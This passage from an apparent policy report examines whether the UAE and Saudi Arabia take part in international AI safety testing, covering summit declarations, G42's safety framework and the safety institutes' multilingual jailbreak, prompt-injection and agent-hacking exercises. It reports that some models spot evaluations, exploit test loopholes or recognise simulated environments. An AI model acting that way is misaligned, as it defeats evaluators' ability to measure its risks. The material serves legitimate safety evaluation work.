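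Whatever the reason, not signing in Paris had little to do with the network. The US and the UK did not sign either, and both remained members. The other eight members signed. The UK objected that the text did not go far enough on global governance and national security, and it became Network Coordinator ten months after the summit.

The signatories made no commitments on testing and did not mention AI safety institutes. They dealt mainly with subjects such as access to AI in poorer countries, energy and jobs. Near the end, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. They came closest to mentioning testing when they listed "audit" among the activities that a new initiative on public interest AI would support. The UAE is not among the nine founding members of that initiative named by the Élysée.

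Summit plans can also lapse easily. In Seoul, ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Both Gulf states and most of the network's members had endorsed the plan, and none of them had to explain what happened to it.

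### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Heads of state, technology executives and policymakers attended the five-day event. Both Gulf states endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Saudi Arabia's entry into the Global Partnership on AI, a separate intergovernmental body, became public at the summit.

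The National (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when the Indian government announced the declaration. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is slightly longer, with 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development. It includes all ten members of the network, but also China, Russia and Iran, so being on it isn't evidence that other governments trust a country with sensitive test methods.

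The declaration is vaguer about testing than the other texts, and it never uses the word "safety". Under the heading of secure and trusted AI, the governments recognised the value of security in AI systems and of voluntary, industry-led measures. They took note of most of the new initiatives, using the weakest verb available.

The Trusted AI Commons is the useful part for a country outside the network. It is a voluntary platform that collects technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices, and the governments described it as something "all can access and adapt to their contexts". If the platform works as described, a tester in Riyadh could take a benchmark from it, translate the questions into Arabic and run them on a model without asking anyone's permission. However, the declaration does not list the benchmarks the platform holds, and a public benchmark does not show a tester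 how to do elicitation well.

The declaration also includes the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, which could easily be confused with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is meant to connect research institutions that use AI in scientific work. It has no stated role in testing AI models, and joining it would not make a country a member of the safety institutes' network.

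### Both states' part in the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific review of what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them. The review became the International AI Safety Report, and both Gulf states have advised on every edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

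Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first report. Each country that attended Bletchley could nominate one person. The panel would meet at least twice, comment on drafts and see a near-final version. If members disagreed with the text, the chair would decide, and those members could ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also had the final say over the report's scope and who wrote it.

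Saudi Arabia's representative on the panel has been Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA throughout. The OECD profile *Fahad Ali Albalawi* describes him as a strategy adviser at SDAIA who has founded a start-up that develops secure AI systems and been a visiting professor at Berkeley. The UAE first nominated Marwan Alserkal, from the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. By July 2025, Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in the government's office for AI and the digital economy, had replaced him, according to the UK Government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*. Both UAE nominees came from the centre of government rather than from the Cybersecurity Council, which governs the country's test lab.

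The panel has had some influence. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) thanks the panel's members for helping to shape the scope of the interim version and for commenting on the full draft. Twenty-nine countries nominated members for the second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which lists both Albalawi and AlMalek among its 92 authors.

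This partly supports the headline in Al Riyadh Daily, which said Saudi Arabia participated "in drafting" the report. But Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" and that an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. The newspaper also said the report proposed ways to strengthen safety standards and governance, although the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

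Commenting on such a report is different from testing a model. Bengio and colleagues found, for example, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A panel member who read that sentence in draft could ask which tests it relied on, whether the wording went further than the results, and whether anyone had tried the questions in Arabic. But serving on the panel would not let that person question the model, give it better tools or read a record of its attempts, which is how testers produce new results.

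The difference between reading published scores and reading an evaluation's logs matters more as models get harder to test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Someone who reads only published scores can learn that this happens in general, but a tester who reads the logs of a particular evaluation may see that it happened there, and can then discard the result and redesign the test.

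A review of published research is also always somewhat out of date. The text of the first full report was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, that was significantly stronger than any earlier one on several of the hardest tests. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) therefore opens with a note warning that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. A testing body with pre-deployment access to o3 could have examined the model itself, but neither a place on the panel nor membership of the network guarantees such access.

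The panel gives both governments regular contact with people who run tests, because AISI staff provide part of the report's secretariat. The Emirati company G42 was among the industry reviewers of both full reports, and the 2026 list also includes a "HumAIn", which may be the Saudi company Humain.

A country doesn't have to belong to the network to take part in the report. China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia each nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition without being in the network. The US is in the network but is not on that edition's list of nominating countries, although it had a representative on the panel as recently as July 2025.

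## What G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges about how they would test and release advanced models. Two of them, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), were Emirati, as Stickings reported in *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024). No Saudi developer appears to have signed. G42 later published the safety framework it had promised, but TII had not published one by December 2025.

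Whether the two signatures prove that the UAE, though outside the network, already takes part in shared AI testing depends on what the developers promised, who was to see their results, and what they then did.

### The eight clauses

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the eight numbered clauses of the commitments in full. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

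In clause I, the developers promise to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during its training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. They should also consider outside evaluations as appropriate, such as those by third-party evaluators (organisations that test a model they did not build), the developers' home governments or other bodies those governments choose.

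Under Clause II, each developer sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and then checks how close its models are to that threshold. For instance, a developer might decide that it could not tolerate a model that guides a beginner through making a biological weapon. The developer should explain how it chose the threshold, give specific examples and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate.

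Under clauses III and IV, developers explain which safeguards would keep a risk below the threshold and what they will do if a model reaches it. A developer can still release such a model if it judges that the safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do this, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model. This is the strongest promise in the text, but the developer decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

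Developers also promise to keep investing in this work and to contribute to emerging best practice and international standards (clause V). They promise to assign people and resources to the work (clause VI).

The last two clauses cover openness. Clause VII commits developers to report publicly on how they carry out the pledges, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home government, as appropriate. Clause VIII commits them to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing their models, so a company could comply by explaining that no outsider does.

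The signatories defined a home government as that of the country where the developer is headquartered. An American developer that shares confidential results with its home government therefore shares them with a member of the network, whose institute, CAISI, can check them against its own tests. G42 and TII would share theirs with the UAE, which is outside the network, and neither has promised to send anything to a member.

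The pledges also apply only to frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Neither Emirati developer makes models at that level, so most of their promises about testing have yet to take effect. The promise to publish a framework, however, had a deadline.

### Who signed

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were G42 and TII from the UAE, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. When the UK government announced the pledges, it cited Zhipu.ai and TII to show how far support had spread.

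Four more companies, none of them Saudi, had joined by December 2025: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. The list comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, was created in May 2025, three months after the last recorded change to the official list of signatories, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Humain could presumably still have asked to join, since four other companies did so after the summit, but there is no sign that it did. Its lack of a frontier model would not have prevented it from joining, because G42 and TII signed without one.

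### TII's missing framework

TII missed the Paris deadline and had still not published a framework ten months later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name it among six signatories that had failed to publish, along with 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight out of twenty because it includes IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues count neither as having published nor as having failed to. Both counts include TII and Zhipu.ai, the two companies that the British government had held up as examples.

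The pledges cover only frontier models and Falcon is not one, so TII could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument has some merit for testing, but it is a poor excuse for not publishing a framework. According to METR, two other companies without frontier models, G42 and the American start-up Magic, each published a policy that starts with light tests and requires intensive ones only if the company's models approach the frontier. TII could have written something similar in a few pages.

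A framework would be useful in TII's case because it has released Falcon models for anyone to download. Once the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw the model, so any test for dangerous abilities has to come before release. As of December 2025, TII had published no policy describing that test or what result would stop a release. It may run such tests privately, and it may have published a framework since then.

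### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework in the first week of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, helped write it.

G42 committed to watching for two dangerous abilities, according to the passages METR quotes. A model would reach the biological threshold if it enabled someone with only introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helped design new, much more damaging ones. It would reach the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage". Neither threshold is numerical, so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results showed that a model had crossed it.

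G42 has since written, in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (October 2025), that the framework also has thresholds for risks from autonomous decision-making. But G42's online summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as potential additions, and METR's comparison lists the framework as covering the two original areas. Google DeepMind's policy covers five areas, including the risk that a model works against its developers.

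G42 promised to test its models in two stages. It would start with benchmarks, some public and some its own, and move to in-depth evaluation if they could not rule out a dangerous ability. The in-depth evaluation would include elicitation, including retraining a model to get past its refusals. G42 added that it may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language. Arabic tests would fill a gap, but this wording does not commit G42 to running them.

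The results determine which safeguards a model needs. G42 defined four levels of protection against misuse and four against theft. At level 2 for misuse, even a determined user should be unable to get reliable advice on weapons by tricking the model. At level 4 for theft, G42's security should withstand concerted, state-backed attempts to steal the weights. G42 must restrict a model's release if it cannot reach the required level of misuse protection, and must stop developing the model's abilities if it cannot reach the required level of security.

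A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the framework. Its four members are all G42 executives: the general counsel, the head of technology risk and the two who lead the company's responsible AI work. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) says Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, leads the board, and reports that outside safety experts would contribute to the company's internal risk analysis. G42 also promised that outsiders would review the framework every year. That review would assess whether the rules are adequate rather than test a model.

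By October 2025, G42 had reassigned oversight of frontier models to a Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee, according to its transparency report. The report does not explain what became of the board. A separate review committee can halt projects in extreme cases, and a responsible AI team must approve each project before it goes ahead. The report still refers to annual external audits in the future tense. It describes G42's procedures at length but does not include how any model scored against the biological or cyber threshold.

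G42 does not seem to have revised the framework itself. The first annual review would have been due in about February 2026. In that month, G42's *Publications* listed only the February 2025 version, and in May 2026 G42 was still offering the framework without mentioning a revision.

### How G42's framework compares with others

METR checked twelve company policies for nine elements, including thresholds, elicitation and conditions for halting development. G42's policy was one of six that contained all nine, along with those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

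METR recorded only whether each element was present. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). The median was 18%.

Third place is impressive for a company that does not build frontier models, but the ranking has limits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work or worked at SaferAI and that it helped G42 write its framework. METR helped too, so neither comparison is fully independent of G42. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, and they warn that this could overrate a company with detailed commitments and poor follow-through.

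G42 owes its rank mainly to its governance score, one of four equally weighted parts of the total. It got 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic, but was close to the median on the other three, with 17% for identifying risks, 18% for analysing them and 24% for treating them. Without governance, G42 would average about 20% and drop to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The governance score mostly covers who decides and who checks, and of the four parts it is the weakest indicator of whether a company can test a model well.

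### A G42 model nears a threshold

Suppose G42 trains a model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking. G42's own staff first test it on a public benchmark of, say, 100 hacking tasks. They compare its score with that of another developer's model that an evaluation has already found to be clearly below the cyber threshold. If that model solved 40 tasks and G42's solves 30, G42 presumes that its model is also below the threshold and can stop testing.

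This shortcut saves a lot of work, but it works only if the score of 30 is fair. G42 appears to promise elicitation only for the in-depth stage. If its staff gave the model a bare instruction and few steps in the first round, while the other model's testers had given theirs better tools, G42 could wrongly clear a model that would have solved 60 tasks under the same conditions. The network's work on matching test settings is meant to prevent this kind of error.

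If the model solves 55 tasks, G42 has to run the in-depth evaluation. Under the procedures in its transparency report, separate teams test high-risk and frontier models, and the results go to the committee for frontier models and to the responsible AI team. An executive council above them takes its authority from G42's chief executive and can report to the company's board of directors.

If G42's committee finds the risk too high, the project stops unless the developers can reduce it. The responsible AI team can also withhold its approval. An engineer who thinks colleagues have hidden a bad result can report it through an anonymous hotline. An outside firm runs the hotline, which is also open to G42's partners.

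It is much less clear that anyone outside the company would see the result. Under clause VII, G42 should share details with the UAE government as appropriate. G42 acknowledges that the country's AI ministry is responsible for overseeing AI, but its report describes no step at which the ministry receives test results or approves a release. The report mentions third-party red teaming, in which outsiders deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, but it does not name the outsiders or give them a veto.

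The Emirati state might well hear about the model anyway, because G42's chairman is also the national security adviser. But if the model posed a risk to the country, he would be hearing about it as chairman of the company that built the model, and he would have reasons to want the model released. An official at AISI or Singapore's institute would have no stake in the release, but would learn of the result only if G42 chose to share it.

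G42 has also promised to define a more advanced threshold, with stronger safeguards, once a model reaches the current one. The governance board proposes such changes and G42's executive leadership committee approves them. This is a reasonable way to keep rules up to date, and other developers do much the same, but it means that the managers who want to sell the model also approve the rules for the next one.

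### Does a company's signature bring the UAE into shared evaluation?

The best case for saying yes starts with the signatories' ties to the state. TII is part of an Abu Dhabi government council, so its signature was nearly the state's own, and the national security adviser heads G42. Both promised in clause V to contribute to best practice and international standards. G42 then wrote its framework with METR, whose staff design the kind of tests the network's members discuss.

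G42 has also released tools that other testers can use. According to Fast Company Middle East, G42 introduced the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform that measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. It also runs AraGen, a public leaderboard that scores models' Arabic answers on six qualities, including honesty and harmlessness. In its transparency report, G42 describes a training programme that had 130 annotators at work and teaches Emiratis skills such as red teaming language models. Few of the network's members could easily find that many Arabic speakers to check a model's answers.

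Through this work G42, rather than the UAE government, takes part in the wider field of AI testing. In the network's joint testing exercises, several government bodies test the same model, compare their results and work out why they differ. G42 tests its own models and decides who sees the results. When it compares a model with one that others have already evaluated, it uses their published results, as any reader could, but nobody checks G42's results in return. *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, from Middle East AI News, describes a separate plan to monitor American chips, which concerns hardware rather than model testing.

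The argument that state ownership turns a company's pledge into a national one is weaker than it looks. By that logic, the pledge from TII, a government body, should count for most, but it is the one that went unfulfilled. The government on whose behalf the companies supposedly signed also has no known team that tests models for the dangers in G42's framework, since its national test lab mostly checks resistance to attack.

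The records of companies in other countries give another reason to doubt that a signature brings a country into shared evaluation. If it did, they should be somewhat related to the countries' place in the network. The scores below come from Stelling and colleagues.

| Signatory | Headquarters | Published a framework by December 2025? | Score | Is the country in the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
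| G42 | UAE | Yes | 24% | No |
| TII | UAE | No | None | No |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | 10% | Yes |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes | 8% | Yes |
| Mistral AI | France | No | None | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai | China | No | None | No |

G42's framework, as written, is better than those of the Canadian and South Korean companies, yet Canada and South Korea are in the network and the UAE is not. France is a member although Mistral AI did not publish a framework. China had three signatories by the end of 2025, one more than the UAE, but that doesn't mean China took a larger part in shared government testing.

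The inference therefore does not hold, though G42 could bring it closer to the truth without waiting for the UAE to join the network. It could invite AISI or another institute to test its next large model in Arabic and English before release and to publish the results. It could also ask the Cybersecurity Council to repeat G42's cyber tests. Either step would give someone outside the company a result to compare with G42's own.

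## What the network produces and who can use it

The network's members have worked together mainly on checking one team's results against another's. By October 2026 they had published three joint testing exercises. They have also agreed on guidance for running evaluations. Anyone can read the reports and the guidance and download much of the software behind them. The members keep some material among themselves, and early access to new models depends on the companies that build them.

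Korea AISI lists testing, AI-generated content and risk assessment as the network's three tracks of work. The last two have produced less than testing. At the launch in 2024, the members issued a research agenda on AI-generated content and a statement on risk assessments, which they agreed should be transparent and reproducible, among other things.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
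|---|---|---|---|
| Members that ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK, Australia | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed |
| Languages | Fourteen in one of three tests | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| Arabic | Probably | No | No |

### The pilot exercise

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes held the first exercise, a rehearsal in which they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. Their experts met weekly to coordinate, according to NIST. The institutes used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer, so testers can see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages.

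The testers used GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 even though they knew both were probably saturated, meaning that good models all score too highly on them to be told apart. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than to produce new results.

The testers learned that small differences in method, and in how they optimise a model, can change the results, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported. For example, if a scoring program in London rejected "12.0" where the right answer is "12", and one in Singapore accepted it, the same model would look worse at arithmetic in London.

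The American team ran the language test and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). MMMLU's standard public version includes Arabic, so the pilot probably covered it. But MMMLU tests general knowledge, and a model could do well on it in Arabic while its safeguards failed in that language.

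### Safeguards in ten languages

In the second exercise, the members checked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work. Singapore AISI gave a first summary in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) on the opening day of the Paris summit. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account of the language tests in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

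The testers started with 699 prompts in English. More than a third were jailbreaks or prompt injections, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which produced over 6,000 new prompts, though they translated only part of the set for some languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and human annotators at the members' institutes checked the ratings.

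Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them handled these acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, though, both models did clearly worse in English than in their best other language.

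The judge model's mistakes matter to anyone who hopes to automate this work. Its ratings differed from the human annotators' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair they had from a named person. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge model rated the answer acceptable because it contained a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because it seemed to encourage the user.

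Translation also caused problems. Canada's annotators noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture. They also recommend running each test several times, since most of their results come from a single run and few annotators.

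### Fraud, leaks and hacking by AI agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, and every member except the US took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the results.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members dropped Cantonese and Malay from the earlier set of languages and added Hindi. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools so that obeying a bad instruction would harm nobody. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others paired an innocent request with a prompt injection, such as an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Other tasks were innocent but contained a hidden risk. For instance, an agent asked to publish tweets from a file should notice that one contains a password.

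The larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%, well below the rates for chat answers in the second exercise. An agent could fail by doing harm, but also by refusing an innocent task or by not managing to use the tools. Such technical failures affected about 30% of innocent tasks in English.

A score that mixes safety with competence can mislead, as Canada's testers found in Farsi. When the user's request was innocent, both agents scored higher in Farsi than in English, even when the task contained a hidden malicious instruction. The testers concluded that the agents were less able to carry out harmful instructions in Farsi, often starting a harmful task but completing only part of it. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, which the pass rates alone would not show.

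Automatic judging was less reliable for agents than for chat. The two judge models disagreed with humans on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judges were generally least accurate in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and they tended to be too lenient. A few agents also identified the test environment as simulated. One made up personal details for a US social security application while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly, so it is hard to tell what it would have done with a real form.

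The UK led the tests on hacking. It ran them with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The three members tested two downloadable models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from another, Cybench. The models attempted each task ten times under a common set-up. Each member then changed different settings to see their effects.

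Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and neither did taking away one of the agent's tools. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks that it failed, which looks like a good reason to give it more. But doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because it tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter for Model E, which did worse at high values. (The report's closing summary attributes this to Model F, but the detailed analysis points to E.)

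These results seem to conflict with the pilot's lesson that small differences in method can change a score, but both may be right. Seah and colleagues tested two models that were fairly weak at hacking, and they warn that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget.

Reading the logs showed that some of the agents' failures came from faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to encrypt.py as encrypt.txt, which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test machines in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could often have worked around these faults, but the scores may still understate their hacking skill.

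### Who did the work, and in which languages

Members' roles in these exercises varied. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did and found that the leaders always ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them. Singapore and the UK led in all three exercises. Australia, whose institute was still being set up in 2026, ran tests in the later two.

Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method, so Kenya got the results for its own tasks from another member. Kenya's case supports Adan and colleagues' argument that taking part in an evaluation is different from being able to carry one out independently.

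They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. Published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and a country may prefer a smaller role. Canada is rich and still ran no models, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Roles can also change quickly. The EU's AI Office is recorded only as giving input in the second exercise, but five months later it was running hacking tests.

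Neither of the later exercises included Arabic, although several members could surely find Arabic speakers. Vij and colleagues explain that the members wanted a mix of languages with plentiful training data and languages with little, and chose ones in which the institutes had native speakers. Canada handled Farsi, which uses a version of the Arabic script but is an unrelated language, so readers can infer little about Arabic from its results. The members tested Hindi and Telugu without India, so a language can be included without its own country in the network if an institute has speakers with time to translate prompts and check answers.

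### The guidance of 2026

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise up to October 2026. The members had turned to writing guidance.

In February 2026 the network's members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, based on workshops in San Diego two months earlier. Many of the points listed by the UK AI Security Institute are ordinary good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe it well enough for others to repeat, state how uncertain the result is and check the records for faults. They should also write their main findings so that policymakers can understand them. The members agreed that a test should realistically estimate either a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the test's purpose.

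The members had not settled what evaluators should prioritize when they are short of money and staff, how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it, or how much evaluators should reveal about their methods. They also had not settled whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, and they disagreed about how flexible report templates should be.

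Individual institutes have since offered answers to some of these questions. According to AISI, France's institute recommends identifying the decision a test will inform, starting with a light test, and testing further only if that finds something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems under realistic conditions, and Canada's wrote about what to share. The other members have not adopted these views as common guidance.

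The members published their first joint guidance document, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. NAAIMES stands for the network's new name. The document is meant for third-party evaluators and covers automated evaluations that use existing benchmarks, where a program or another model marks the answers.

Before relying on a benchmark, a tester should check that it measures the intended ability and is neither too easy nor too hard. It also helps to know whether the questions may have been in the model's training data.

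NAAIMES says that for results to be comparable, answers should always be marked the same way for every model, but the way of asking can vary with the purpose. A company that wants to know which model performs better with its standard prompt should give both models that prompt. A government that wants to know the most each model can do may have to word the question differently for each, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another.

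The advice on elicitation is the most specific. Following the suggested proportions, a tester with 200 biology questions might use 5 to explore how the model behaves, 145 for tuning and 50 for the final test. The tester adjusts the instructions and settings until the model does as well as it can on the 145 tuning questions, and only then runs the last 50 and reports that score. Tuning and testing on the same questions would produce instructions that fit those questions unusually well, so the score would overstate what the model can do on other questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

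NAAIMES also recommends starting with small trial runs and recording the model's version and the company hosting it. The host matters because the same model can perform differently from one company to another, for example if one compresses it to save money. Testers should look out for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. If another model does the marking, people should check a sample of its marks, as the two later exercises showed.

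The guidance leaves out much of what a government worried about dangerous models would want. It does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes red teaming and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, although these studies would be the most direct way to learn whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. NAAIMES refers readers to other publications for tests of agents, which raise extra problems such as how to set up their tools. The members plan to work on agents next.

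### The American draft behind the guidance

Much of the network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI, the network's American member. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments from anyone until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

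The network's document follows the first two parts closely and often refers to the American draft for details. It adds advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation. It has no equivalent of the third part, so evaluators who want help analysing results will also need the American draft.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, notes that the draft is voluntary. Searches up to December 2026 found no final version, so the network's guidance is partly based on a text that may still change.

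The American government is open about wanting this influence. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI takes part to further practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Evaluators anywhere can separate tuning questions from test questions, whatever their politics. But the network's members decide which methods become common practice, and the US appears to have had the largest role in the first set.

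### What anyone can use

The network's work, and the work of its members around it, falls into three levels of access.

| Level | Who controls access | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Nobody, once it is published | Exercise reports, guidance, Inspect, Moonshot, translated test prompts |
| Shared among members | The members that hold the material | Planning of exercises, working discussions, full sets of answers for annotation, unpublished benchmarks |
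| Negotiated with developers | The developer | Tests before release, reduced safeguards, confidential technical details |

The institutes make a lot of their work public. The UK's institute offers Inspect, free software that sends test questions to a model, handles errors and records the results. Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job. Both include many public benchmarks, which saves a new evaluator weeks of programming. CAISI also helped write NIST AI 800-3, a public guide to the statistics of evaluations, which NIST's *New Report* introduces.

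The third exercise shows how useful public tools can be. The US did not take part, but the testers ran Cybench with code that CAISI, the US center, had published online.

An evaluator outside the network could repeat much of the second exercise, because the translated prompts are in Moonshot's public repository and both tested models are free to download. The match would not be exact, because Vij and colleagues do not name the judge model or say which tested model got which score. The evaluator would also need people to check the answers, since the exercise showed that the judge model could not be trusted alone. To add Arabic, the evaluator would need to translate the 699 English prompts and adapt them to a particular country's laws and customs.

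### What members share with each other

Canada's institute makes the best argument for keeping some material out of public view. Its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry department (ISED), still recommends that evaluators normally reveal what they tested, how they tested it and how uncertain the result is. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for instance, a 95% confidence interval might run from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better.

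The institute then makes exceptions, most clearly for tests concerning cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, an evaluator may need detailed questions and the correct answers. Anyone who obtained those answers would have some of the help that the test was designed to detect. The institute would let evaluators share such material only with vetted recipients who need it for a legitimate purpose. The public would receive a description of how the evaluator built and checked the test, perhaps with some harmless invented examples.

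Successful jailbreaks are another exception, because a full account of one would show readers how to repeat it. ISED suggests that evaluators could send such details securely to the developer or to government bodies, such as the network's members. It does not say that a government has to be a member to receive them.

Evaluators have a different reason to withhold harmless questions. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data, and the model may then remember the answers. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of their questions to reduce this risk much. It sees keeping such private tests as a good job for the network's members.

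Private tests can benefit people who never see them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced AITE, a programme that scores developers' models on data the developers cannot see. Its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. A similar service for dangerous abilities would let more countries use sensitive tests without circulating the questions, though they would learn little about how to do elicitation from a score alone.

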